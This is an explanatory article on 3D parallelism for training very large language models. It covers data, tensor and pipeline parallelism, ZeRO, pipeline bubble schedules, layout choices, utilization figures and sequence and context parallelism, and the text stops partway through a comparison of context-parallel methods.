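# 3D parallelism: combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to train very large models

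## What has to be divided, and the three ways to divide it

3D parallelism divides the training of one neural network across hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) in three ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and different training examples. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, and pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) set out the standard combination, which they named PTD-P, in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. The largest model they ran had 1.008 trillion parameters.

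### Memory and time

Training has to be divided among GPUs because the model does not fit in the memory of one, and even if it did, one GPU would take far too long. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 288 years on a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU.

A large language model is usually a transformer, a stack of nearly identical layers (128 in the trillion-parameter model). Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is called the hidden size. The trillion-parameter model used sequences of 2,048 tokens and a hidden size of 25,600. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both mostly multiply their inputs by matrices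 of weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts.

A training step begins with a forward pass, which runs sequences through the layers and measures the error of the model's predictions. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed. Finally, an optimizer, usually Adam, uses the gradients to update the weights. The sequences used for one update form the global batch. They usually pass through the model in small portions called microbatches, whose gradients are added together before the update.

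All this leaves much more in memory than the weights. Narayanan, in the 2025 lecture *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*, counted 18 bytes for every parameter:

| What a GPU stores for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, in 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Gradient, in 32-bit precision | 4 |
| Master copy of the weight, in 32-bit precision | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
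| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

At 18 bytes per parameter, the training state for 1.008 trillion parameters takes about 18.1 terabytes. The GPUs of 2021 held 80 gigabytes each, so the training state alone would fill 227 of them. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter because it keeps gradients in 16 bits, but the difference matters little at this scale.

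Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 gigabytes for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with a batch of 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens each. Activation recomputation reduced this to about 8 gigabytes. With this method, the GPU discards most activations and computes them again during the backward pass, which increases computation by about a third.

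Once the state lies on many GPUs, they have to exchange data, mostly through collective operations, in which every GPU of a group takes part. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines the four that matter here:

- In an all-reduce, each GPU contributes an array of numbers and every GPU receives the sum of all the arrays.
- In a reduce-scatter, the GPUs form the same sum, but each receives only its own slice of it.
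- In an all-gather, each GPU contributes a slice and every GPU receives the whole.
- In an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU.

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce, and several memory savings depend on that identity.

### Data parallelism

The simplest method divides only the batch. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch and computes its own gradients. An all-reduce combines the gradients so that all copies make the same update and stay identical. This exchange is needed only once per step, and it overlaps well with computation. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain in *PyTorch FSDP* that a GPU can send the gradients of the last layers while it is still computing those of earlier layers.

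Data parallelism has two limits. First, each copy of the model must fit on a GPU. At 18 bytes per parameter, an 80-gigabyte GPU holds at most 4.4 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. Second, each copy needs at least one sequence from the batch, so the batch of 3,072 sequences used for the trillion-parameter model allows at most 3,072 copies. Efficiency drops before that limit, because a GPU with very little to process runs below its capacity and spends a larger share of its time communicating. Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point, since very large batches slow the model's learning.

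Plain data parallelism is also wasteful, because every GPU stores the same 18 bytes for each parameter. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplication in three stages. In the first, each GPU keeps the optimizer state for only one slice of the parameters, updates that slice and sends the new weights to the other GPUs. The second stage also slices the gradients, and the third, ZeRO-3, also slices the weights. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that memory per GPU falls from 120 gigabytes to 31.4 with the first stage, 16.6 with the second and 1.9 with the third.

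The first two stages of ZeRO add no traffic to plain data parallelism. An all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, each moving about one number per parameter. ZeRO applies the reduce-scatter to the gradients and the all-gather to the updated weights. ZeRO-3 gathers the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and also reduces the gradients. It therefore moves about three numbers per parameter, 1.5 times the traffic of plain data parallelism.

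PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) uses the same idea. It groups the layers into units. Before a unit runs, the GPUs gather its weights, and afterwards each GPU frees the slices that belong to other GPUs. In the backward pass, they gather the weights again, compute the gradients and reduce-scatter them. Each GPU therefore needs memory for its own slice of the model plus the largest unit in full.

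Slicing the trillion-parameter model's state over 3,072 GPUs would leave only 5.9 gigabytes on each. A single layer has about 7.9 billion weights, so gathering one would take another 15.7 gigabytes, which would still fit. Memory for weights and optimizer state alone therefore doesn't require splitting the model's computation. The objections to relying on slicing are the traffic between GPUs and the batch size. Every GPU still processes whole sequences, so slicing doesn't raise the limit that the batch size places on the number of GPUs.

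The traffic also grows if the software gathers the weights again for every microbatch. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Under FSDP, throughput fell as they added sub-networks, even though the useful work per token barely changed. They switched to data parallelism that keeps the weights in place and splits only the optimizer state and master weights.

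### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this for transformers with very few exchanges between devices. The MLP block is one example.

The block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B:

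Y = GeLU(XA), Z = YB

Suppose two GPUs split A by rows. Each takes the matching half of X's columns, so XA = X₁A₁ + X₂A₂, and each GPU holds a partial sum for every entry of XA. The GPUs would have to exchange their partial sums before applying GeLU, because the GeLU of a sum differs from the sum of the GeLUs. For example, if the partial sums for one entry are 3 and −3, the correct output is GeLU(0) = 0, but applying GeLU on each GPU first and then adding the results gives about 2.99.

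Splitting A by columns avoids this. Each GPU multiplies the full X by its own columns and gets finished entries, just fewer of them, so it can apply GeLU without asking anyone:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁), Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

The first GPU now holds the first half of Y's columns. The next multiplication combines these columns only with the top half of B's rows, so B is best split by rows, and Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. The GPUs hold partial sums only at this step, and one all-reduce adds them up.

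The backward pass also needs one all-reduce, at the block's input, because both GPUs used the same X and the gradient for X is the sum of their contributions. Attention follows the same pattern. Each GPU takes some of the many independent "heads", and the matrix that combines their outputs is split by rows. Each layer has two blocks, so it needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Recomputing activations repeats the forward pass and adds two more.

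In the trillion-parameter model, each of these exchanges covers 2,048 × 25,600 numbers per sequence, or about 105 megabytes in 16-bit precision. Each of the 128 layers requires four exchanges per microbatch, whereas data parallelism communicates only once per batch. The exchanges are also hard to overlap with computation because the next step depends on their result, so the GPUs mostly wait. FSDP, by contrast, can fetch the next unit's weights ahead of time. As the number of GPUs rises, each multiplication gets smaller, until a GPU can no longer run it efficiently.

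Within those limits, tensor parallelism works well. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, splitting each copy across eight, and each GPU ran at 76% of the speed that a single GPU reached on a smaller model. The GPUs still duplicated some work and memory, because each one ran the steps between the blocks, such as normalization, in full and stored all their activations.

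### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers. With p stages, the first GPU holds the first group of layers, the second GPU the next group, and so on, so there can't be more stages than layers. Each GPU sends its activations to the next in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass. The message is the same size as one tensor-parallel exchange, 105 megabytes per sequence, but it crosses each stage boundary only once in each direction and involves only two GPUs. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tested a 24-layer transformer on GPUs without fast links between them and still got 3.3 times the throughput when they went from two stages to eight.

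Pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle part of the time. If the whole batch moved through the stages as one block, only one GPU would be busy at any moment. GPipe (Huang et al.) therefore splits the batch into m microbatches, so that the second stage can process the first microbatch while the first stage starts on the next one.

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, one per GPU, and eight microbatches, and each microbatch takes one unit of time for a forward pass through a stage and two for a backward pass. GPipe runs all the forward passes first. The first GPU finishes its eighth forward pass at time 8. The last GPU starts three units later, so it finishes its forward passes at time 11 and begins its backward passes. The first gradient takes two units on each of the last three GPUs and reaches the first GPU at time 17. By then the first GPU has been idle for 9 units, compared with 24 units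 of useful work over the whole batch.

In general, each GPU loses the time of p − 1 forward and p − 1 backward passes while the pipeline fills and drains. If a forward pass takes t_f and a backward pass t_b, then:

bubble fraction = (p − 1)(t_f + t_b) / m(t_f + t_b) = (p − 1)/m

In the example, idle time is 3/8, or 37.5%, of useful time. Huang and colleagues divide by total time instead, which gives (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), or 27% for the same schedule. Papers do not always make clear which ratio they use. Huang and colleagues consider the bubble negligible when there are at least four times as many microbatches as stages. That seems generous, because with eight stages and 32 microbatches, GPUs are idle 18% of the time by their formula. They attribute part of the difference to recomputation, which a GPU can begin before the gradient arrives.

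More microbatches make the bubble smaller, but under GPipe they also use more memory, because every GPU keeps the activations of all m microbatches until the backward passes begin. The one-forward-one-backward (1F1B) schedule, which *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training* (2020) introduced in its synchronous form as PipeDream-Flush, reduces this memory use. Each GPU starts with a few forward passes, four on the first GPU of the example and one on the last, and then alternates between one forward and one backward pass. Each backward pass frees the activations of one microbatch, so no GPU holds activations for more than p microbatches at a time. In the example, the maximum is four instead of GPipe's eight, and the bubble stays the same size. Barley, Leis and colleagues confirmed both the memory saving and the unchanged bubble in simulations that include communication time (*A Tabular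 Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training*, 2026).

To shrink the bubble itself, Narayanan and colleagues interleave the stages. Instead of layers 1 to 4, the first of four GPUs might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Each GPU then has v separate chunks of the model (two in this case), a pass through one chunk takes 1/v of the time, and the pipeline fills and drains v times faster:

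bubble fraction = (1/v) × (p − 1)/m

With v = 2, the example's bubble drops to 18.75%. Each microbatch travels around the GPUs v times, so communication also rises by a factor of v. The number of microbatches must be a multiple of p. Throughput rose by up to about 10%, with smaller gains for larger batches because their bubble is already small.

*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits the backward pass, which interleaving treats as one piece of work, into two parts. One part computes the gradient for a layer's input, which the previous stage is waiting for. The other computes the gradient for the layer's weights, which isn't needed until the update at the end of the step. A GPU can postpone the second part until it would otherwise be idle.

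They built several schedules on this. ZB-H1 stays within the peak activation memory of 1F1B and cuts the bubble to a third, if the forward pass and the two backward parts take equal time. ZB-H2 starts more forward passes early on and removes the bubble completely, but needs nearly twice the activation memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches, as *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) points out. For the example of four stages and eight microbatches, the schedules compare as follows:

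| Schedule | Idle units per GPU (24 useful) | Bubble fraction | Peak microbatches in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 9 | 37.5% | 8 |
| 1F1B | 9 | 37.5% | 4 |
| Interleaved 1F1B, v = 2 | 4.5 | 18.75% | more than 4 |
| ZB-H1 | 3 | 12.5% | 4 |
| ZB-H2 | 0 | 0% | 7 |

Another variant, ZB-V, gives each GPU two chunks of layers in a V-shaped order, so the first GPU holds both the first and the last layers. Under the same assumption of equal times, it eliminates the pipeline bubble while using the same amount of memory as 1F1B.

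Eliminating idle time entirely also requires changing the gradient check that precedes each update. Training software normally checks all the gradients together, for instance to scale them down if they are too large overall, which makes every stage wait. Qi and colleagues let each stage update at once and undo the step in the rare case that the check fails. On up to 32 GPUs, their schedules had up to 23% higher throughput than 1F1B at similar memory, and up to 31% higher with extra memory. Compared with interleaved 1F1B, a stronger baseline, their high-memory schedule raised throughput by 21% for a 28.3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs with 96 microbatches, but by only 5% for a 6.2-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with 64 microbatches.

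Memory limits make zero-bubble schedules hard to use on very large models. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) notes that these schedules conflict with activation recomputation, because a GPU that postpones half of the backward pass has to keep activations it would otherwise have released. Large models often need recomputation. Tao and colleagues use it in their larger configurations, which would otherwise exceed their GPUs' memory.

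Long sequences make each microbatch slow and lengthen the bubble, so some newer schedules also split the sequences and send the parts through the pipeline one after another. *BSIPipe* (Ni and Chen, 2026) runs two such pipelines in opposite directions over the same GPUs, so that one fills the other's gaps. With p GPUs and n subsequences, this reduces the idle share of total time from (p − 1)/(n + p − 1) to (p − 1)/(3n + p − 1). For four GPUs and eight subsequences, that is 11% instead of 27%. However, each GPU has to store two sets of weights. The measured speedup over earlier sequence-splitting schedules averaged 1.11 to 1.13 times, on models of 1.3 billion parameters and at most 32 GPUs. How much of it would remain at a thousand times the model size is an open question.

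All of these bubble formulas assume that every stage takes equally long and that messages take no time. The first assumption easily fails in real models, because the first and last stages also convert tokens to numbers and back. Qi and colleagues gave those two stages one layer fewer to compensate. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* reports measured bubbles of up to 30% in current schedules when stages are poorly balanced. The second assumption matters just as much for choosing a schedule. When Barley and colleagues added communication to their simulations, some schedules with smaller bubbles lost their advantage.

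## Setting the data, tensor and pipeline degrees together

PTD-P uses each of the three methods where it adds the least overhead. An engineer chooses a tensor degree t, a pipeline degree p and a data degree d so that t × p × d = n, the number of GPUs. There are d copies of the model, and each occupies t × p GPUs.

No degree can change without affecting the others, and the pipeline bubble shows how. If the global batch has B sequences and each microbatch has b, every pipeline processes m = B/(d × b) microbatches. Putting this and p = n/(t × d) into the bubble formula (p − 1)/m gives:

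bubble fraction = (b/B) × (n/t − d)

For a given number of GPUs, a higher t, a higher d or a larger batch shrinks the bubble, and a larger microbatch enlarges it. Narayanan and colleagues worked out the special cases t = 1 and d = 1 and combined them with measurements to get rules of thumb. They did not search all the combinations automatically.

### The procedure

The first step is to raise t to the number of GPUs in one server, which was eight in 2021. Every doubling of t halves the number of pipeline stages the model needs, but the all-reduces are fast only on the links inside a server. Narayanan and colleagues tested this with a 162-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, varying t and p while keeping their product at 64. Throughput peaked at t = 8. With a lower t, the long pipeline left GPUs idle, and with a higher t, the all-reduces crossed between servers. Across their experiments, a poor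 combination of t and p could halve the throughput.

If the model still doesn't fit, the next step is to raise the pipeline degree, p, only until it does, because every extra stage enlarges the bubble. Pipeline messages are small enough to send between servers.

All remaining GPUs go to the data-parallel degree, d, since copies of the model exchange gradients only once per batch. The test of this step used 64 GPUs to train a 5.9-billion-parameter model small enough to fit on two. At every batch size, throughput fell as the pipeline degree increased and the data-parallel degree decreased. Tensor parallelism also did worse than data parallelism, especially when it extended beyond one server.

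The microbatch size comes next. A larger microbatch gives the GPUs larger matrices, which they multiply more efficiently, but it also leaves fewer microbatches to fill the pipeline. Ignoring communication, the time for one batch is:

(B/(d × b) + p − 1) × (t_f(b) + t_b(b))

Here t_f(b) and t_b(b) are the times of a forward and a backward pass for a microbatch of b sequences. An engineer can measure them for a few values of b and pick the value that gives the lowest total time. For a 91-billion-parameter model with t = 8 and p = 8, the best microbatch size was two sequences. For a one-billion-parameter model with the same degrees, the formula gave four. A good choice of microbatch size raised throughput by up to 15%.

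Interleaving then divides the remaining bubble by v, provided each GPU has at least v layers and the network can carry v times as many pipeline messages.

Whether to recompute activations affects how many pipeline stages a model needs to fit in memory, so in practice it has to be decided along with the parallel degrees. On a 145-billion-parameter model with t = 8 and p = 16, recomputation lowered throughput by up to 33% at small batch sizes. But larger batches fit in memory only with recomputation, and they made the pipeline bubble so much smaller that throughput was up to twice the best result without recomputation.

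Some of these rules needed revision two years later, when *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) tested many layouts for models of 13 to 65 billion parameters on up to 256 GPUs of the same type. Microbatches of a single sequence were best for every model, and splitting the model further was usually better than recomputing activations. Pipeline parallelism was also preferable to tensor parallelism. The 65-billion-parameter model ran fastest with t = 2 and p = 8, and was much slower with t = 8 and p = 2.

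Hagemann and colleagues attribute the difference to newer software, including FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing its largest intermediate results. Their large batch probably mattered too. With 2,048 sequences on 128 GPUs, each pipeline had 256 microbatches, so even eight stages produced a bubble of only 2.7%, which left very little idle time for tensor parallelism to save. The advice to fill the server with tensor parallelism first is therefore strongest when the batch is small relative to the number of GPUs.

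### The trillion-parameter run

The largest run of 2021 had 3,072 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, in servers of eight, so t = 8. The choice of p depends on memory. With 32 stages, a copy of the model would occupy 256 GPUs, and each would hold 71 gigabytes of weights, gradients and optimizer state. Even with recomputation, each GPU also has to keep the input of each of its layers for every microbatch in progress. This takes about 13 gigabytes on the first stage, bringing the total there to 84 gigabytes, which is more than the GPU has.

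With 64 stages of two layers each, the state falls to about 35 gigabytes per GPU and the model fits. Each copy occupies 8 × 64 = 512 GPUs, so d = 6. This layout required recomputation because the first stage would otherwise have needed about 141 gigabytes for activations alone, according to a formula in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022).

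Narayanan and colleagues don't state the microbatch size or v for this run. If each microbatch was one sequence, each of the six pipelines processed 3,072/6 = 512 microbatches, and the bubble without interleaving would be 63/512, or 12.3%. They interleaved the stages, and a GPU with two layers can have at most two chunks, so v was presumably 2, which would halve the bubble to 6.2%.

The alternatives look worse. With t = 4 and p = 128, the bubble would be 24.8%, and interleaving would be impossible because each GPU would have just one layer. With t = 16 and p = 32, the bubble would be only 6.1% even without interleaving, but every tensor-parallel exchange would cross between servers.

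### Traffic and the scatter/gather trick

In an all-reduce among eight GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 times the size of the array. Each layer needs four 105-megabyte all-reduces per microbatch, so each GPU sends about 734 megabytes per layer, not counting the all-reduces that recomputation repeats. Between two pipeline stages, a GPU sends only 105 megabytes in each direction per microbatch.

After the last all-reduce in a stage, all eight GPUs hold the same output array. In a simple implementation, each GPU sends the whole array to its counterpart in the next server, so the same data crosses the network eight times. In the scatter/gather optimization, Narayanan and colleagues had each GPU send a different eighth instead, about 13 megabytes, through its own network card. The receiving GPUs then reassemble the array with an all-gather over the fast links inside their server.

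Over a whole training step, the three methods differ enormously in traffic. The following estimates for the trillion-parameter run assume microbatches of one sequence, v = 2 and 32-bit gradients:

| Method | What each GPU sends | Total per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 734 MB × 2 layers × 512 microbatches | 752 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism, simple | 105 MB × 4 messages × 512 microbatches | 215 GB |
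| Pipeline parallelism, scatter/gather | 13 MB × 4 messages × 512 microbatches | 27 GB |
| Data parallelism | One all-reduce of 2 billion gradients | 13 GB |

The heaviest traffic stays within a server, and only the pipeline and gradient traffic has to cross the slower network.

For a 175-billion-parameter model on 96 GPUs, scatter/gather raised throughput by up to 11%. The gain was largest with interleaving and a large batch, when there are the most pipeline messages. Without scatter/gather, the plain schedule was faster than interleaving at larger batch sizes.

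### Throughput in 2021

Narayanan and colleagues chose the degrees for ten models by these rules. Seven of them are shown here, with d and the state per GPU (at 18 bytes per parameter) calculated from their figures:

| Parameters (billions) | t | p | d | GPUs | Batch | State per GPU | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 512 | 31 GB | 137 | 44% |
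| 7.5 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 34 GB | 142 | 46% |
| 18.4 | 8 | 1 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 41 GB | 135 | 43% |
| 39.1 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 512 | 1,536 | 44 GB | 138 | 44% |
| 145.6 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 1,536 | 2,304 | 41 GB | 148 | 47% |
| 529.6 | 8 | 35 | 9 | 2,520 | 2,520 | 34 GB | 163 | 52% |
| 1,008 | 8 | 64 | 6 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 35 GB | 163 | 52% |

The tensor degree rises to at most eight, and any further splitting of the model uses pipeline parallelism. Model state fills roughly half of each GPU's memory or a little less, leaving the rest for activations.

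A teraFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and each of these GPUs had a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. Together, the 3,072 GPUs reached 502 petaFLOP/s. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of GPUs grew by a factor of 96 and total throughput by a factor of 114. Throughput grew faster because larger models have larger matrices, which GPUs multiply more efficiently. This is a favourable way to measure scaling, since the model and the batch grew along with the cluster.

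Some of the speed came from merging small operations into single GPU programs rather than from how the work was divided. Merging them raised throughput by 19% on the 175-billion-parameter model. The runs measured only speed. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron*, they lasted a few hundred steps, and none of the models finished training.

### What 52% of peak means

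The 52% includes the operations used for recomputation. For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because it computes gradients for both the inputs and the weights. Recomputation adds another two. With unlimited GPU memory, only six of these eight operations would be necessary.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the six or so operations per parameter per token that the forward and backward passes require, as a share of the hardware's peak. It is a better measure for comparing systems, since a system can't raise its MFU by doing extra work such as recomputing activations. The 52% utilization of the trillion-parameter run includes recomputation, which adds about two operations to those six, so its MFU was about three quarters of 52%, or 39%.

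Later results are consistent with this correction. Korthikanti and colleagues measured an MFU of 42.1% for a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 GPUs with full recomputation, close to the 39% implied by the 2021 figure for that size. When they avoided most of the recomputation, MFU rose to 54.2%. Hagemann and colleagues converted the 2021 results for the 18-, 39- and 76-billion-parameter models and got 34 to 35%, slightly above the 32 to 34% that exactly three quarters would give. They got higher figures because they estimated the step times with a formula that omits part of the attention arithmetic, but then counted that part as useful work.

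The same eight operations give a quick estimate of training time. For T tokens, P parameters and n GPUs that each perform X operations per second:

training time ≈ 8TP/(nX)

Narayanan and colleagues assumed 450 billion tokens for the trillion-parameter model. Training would then take 8 × (450 × 10⁹) × (1,008 × 10⁹) = 3.63 × 10²⁴ operations. At 163 teraFLOP/s each, 3,072 GPUs perform 5.01 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so training would take 7.25 million seconds, or 84 days. The factor of 8 is correct only if the throughput includes recomputation; for a throughput based on MFU, which excludes it, the factor is 6.

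The estimate is based on 450 billion training tokens, which seemed enough for a trillion-parameter model in 2021. In the 2025 lecture, Narayanan noted that model sizes had since stayed roughly the same while the number of training tokens had increased drastically. Training the same model on ten times as many tokens would take ten times as long on the same GPUs.

### The comparison with ZeRO-3

ZeRO-3 was the main alternative in 2021. Narayanan and colleagues compared the two methods on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. The training times are for 300 billion tokens:

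| GPUs | ZeRO-3 microbatch | ZeRO-3, teraFLOP/s per GPU | PTD-P, teraFLOP/s per GPU | ZeRO-3, days | PTD-P, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 4 | 144 | 153 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 2 | 88 | 149 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 1 | 44 | 141 | 74 | 23 |

With 384 GPUs, PTD-P was only 6% faster. With 768 it was about 70% faster, and with 1,536 it was more than three times as fast. The pattern was the same for a model with 530 billion parameters.

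Under ZeRO-3, each doubling of the GPUs halved the number of sequences per GPU, but every GPU still had to gather all the weights. This took about a terabyte of traffic per GPU in each step, regardless of the number of GPUs. The training times imply that a step took about 65 seconds on both 768 and 1,536 GPUs, as expected if moving the weights determined the step time.

PTD-P slowed down much less, and the pipeline bubble could account for all of the slowdown. Each copy of the model occupied 96 GPUs. If those GPUs were split as t = 8 and p = 12 without interleaving, the bubble grew from 2.9% to 5.7% and then to 11.5%. Starting from 153 teraFLOP/s, that growth alone would lower throughput to 149 and then 141, which matches the measurements. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores communication.

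The experiment shows that ZeRO-3 without tensor parallelism scales badly when the batch is fixed, but it doesn't show that slicing the weights is a bad idea in general. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that adding tensor parallelism might improve the scaling. Several GPUs could then share a sequence, so the microbatch would not have to shrink as fast. The ranking has also changed on newer hardware. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.27 to 1.31 times the throughput of a tuned 3D-parallel setup from gathering weights instead of using a pipeline.

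### A fixed batch on more GPUs

Later training runs used the same approach. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with t = 8, p = 12 and d = 64 on 6,144 newer H100 GPUs, reaching 41% of peak throughput according to Narayanan's lecture. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a ByteDance system, built on the Megatron-LM software, that trained a 175-billion-parameter model with t = 8, p = 8 and v = 6 on up to 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation.

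With the batch fixed at 6,144 sequences, MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the number of GPUs rose from 3,072 to 12,288, so four times the GPUs gave 3.7 times the throughput.

The extra GPUs all went to data parallelism, so d rose from 48 to 192. With microbatches of one sequence (an assumption), the number of microbatches per pipeline fell from 128 to 32:

- On 3,072 GPUs, the bubble was (1/6) × 7/128 = 0.9%.
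- On 12,288 GPUs, it was (1/6) × 7/32 = 3.6%.

This alone would lower MFU from 59.1% to about 57.5%, roughly 40% of the actual drop. Without interleaving, the bubble would have grown from 5.5% to 21.9%.

Communication probably accounts for most of the rest. The GPUs had to combine gradients as large as before, but a step now took 6.3 seconds instead of 23.7, so there was less computation to overlap with the communication. Jiang and colleagues give the same explanation. In a separate test with a 530-billion-parameter model, they increased the batch size with the number of GPUs, and throughput rose almost in proportion up to 11,200 GPUs.

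Megatron-LM reached an MFU of only 41.2% at 12,288 GPUs, but MegaScale differs from it in more than how it divides the work. Jiang and colleagues also changed the model, running the attention and MLP blocks side by side and limiting how far back each token can attend. On 256 GPUs, these changes accounted for 5.6 of the 17.6 percentage points that MegaScale gained over Megatron-LM, and better overlap of communication with computation accounted for 6.2.

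Tripling the batch size added another 3 points by shrinking the pipeline bubble. Replacing Adam with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, made this possible. In a test on a 13-billion-parameter model, LAMB with four times the batch size reached the same error as Adam after about 250 billion tokens.

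## Adding sequence, context and expert parallelism

The models of 2021 processed 2,048 tokens at a time and used all their weights on every token. Sequences have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. To train these models, engineers have added three more ways to divide the work among GPUs. Sequence parallelism splits the activations that tensor parallelism leaves duplicated, context parallelism splits long sequences throughout the model, and expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs.

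These combinations are often called "4D" or "5D" parallelism, but usage varies. For Llama 3, Meta used "4D" to mean the original three plus context parallelism, and "5D" commonly adds expert parallelism. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts five dimensions but lists seven in a table. Sequence parallelism is rarely counted as a dimension because it runs on the same GPUs as tensor parallelism. Expert parallelism also reuses GPUs already included in other degrees, so multiplying all five degrees doesn't give the number of GPUs.

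### Sequence parallelism

With tensor parallelism alone, every GPU still normalizes all the tokens between blocks and stores the results. Normalization treats each token separately, so Korthikanti and colleagues gave each of the t GPUs only 1/t of the tokens for these steps. Before a block, an all-gather assembles the full sequence on every GPU. At the end of the block, a reduce-scatter adds up the GPUs' partial sums and leaves each GPU with the results for its own tokens. In the backward pass, the all-gather becomes a reduce-scatter and the reduce-scatter becomes an all-gather.

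Together, the all-gather and the reduce-scatter move as much data as the all-reduce they replace. The only extra traffic comes in the backward pass, when each GPU has to gather the full input again because it kept only its own slice. By Fan, Narayanan and colleagues' count, this raises traffic to 1.25 times that of tensor parallelism alone, but the extra gather can overlap with computation.

For a microbatch of b sequences of s tokens, a hidden size of h and a attention heads, tensor parallelism alone leaves each GPU with this many bytes of activations per layer:

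sbh × (10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht))

Sequence parallelism reduces the duplicated term, 10, to 10/t. The last term comes from the attention scores, which use a lot of memory but need little computation. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore discarded only these scores and recomputed them in the backward pass, a method they called selective recomputation.

For the trillion-parameter model, with 160 heads, t = 8 and microbatches of one sequence, the formulas give these totals for the first pipeline stage:

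| Method | Bytes per layer | Activations on the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | sbh(10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht)) | 141 GB |
| With selective recomputation | sbh(10 + 24/t) | 87 GB |
| With sequence parallelism | sbh(34/t + 5as/(ht)) | 82 GB |
| With both | 34sbh/t | 29 GB |
| With full recomputation | 2sbh | 13 GB |

Weights, gradients and optimizer state take another 35 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes, so without full recomputation the model fits only with both methods.

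Full recomputation added 39% to the time of a forward and backward pass through one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, while the two new methods together added 4%. For the models with 530 billion and a trillion parameters, the overhead fell from 36% to 2%. Throughput over whole training steps rose by 29 to 32%, and the trillion-parameter model reached an MFU of 56.3% on 512 GPUs. That test used a single copy of the model, so it didn't include the gradient exchange between copies. Because the overhead is so small, there is little reason to use tensor parallelism without sequence parallelism.

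### Context parallelism

Sequence parallelism splits a sequence only across the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group, usually eight. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, the 29 gigabytes in the table would become 1.8 terabytes. Engineers also tend to hold the number of tokens in a batch constant, so longer sequences leave fewer sequences to distribute.

Context parallelism splits the sequence across GPUs, and each GPU keeps its part through the whole model. Most operations process each token separately and need no communication between GPUs, but attention requires it. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine the weight given to each of their values, and many of those keys and values are on other GPUs.

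One solution is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU keeps its own queries and passes keys and values to its neighbour, block by block, until every block has reached every GPU. It computes attention on one block while the next arrives, then merges the partial results. Another solution, called Ulysses, uses an all-to-all to regroup the data so that each GPU has the whole sequence but only some of the heads. After attention, a second all-to-all restores the original split.

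Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyDra*, compare the traffic of the two methods. For a sequence of S tokens over c GPUs, with H query heads and H_kv key-value heads, each GPU sends approximately this many head-sized vectors:

ring: 2 × S × H_kv

all-to-all: 4 × S × H/c

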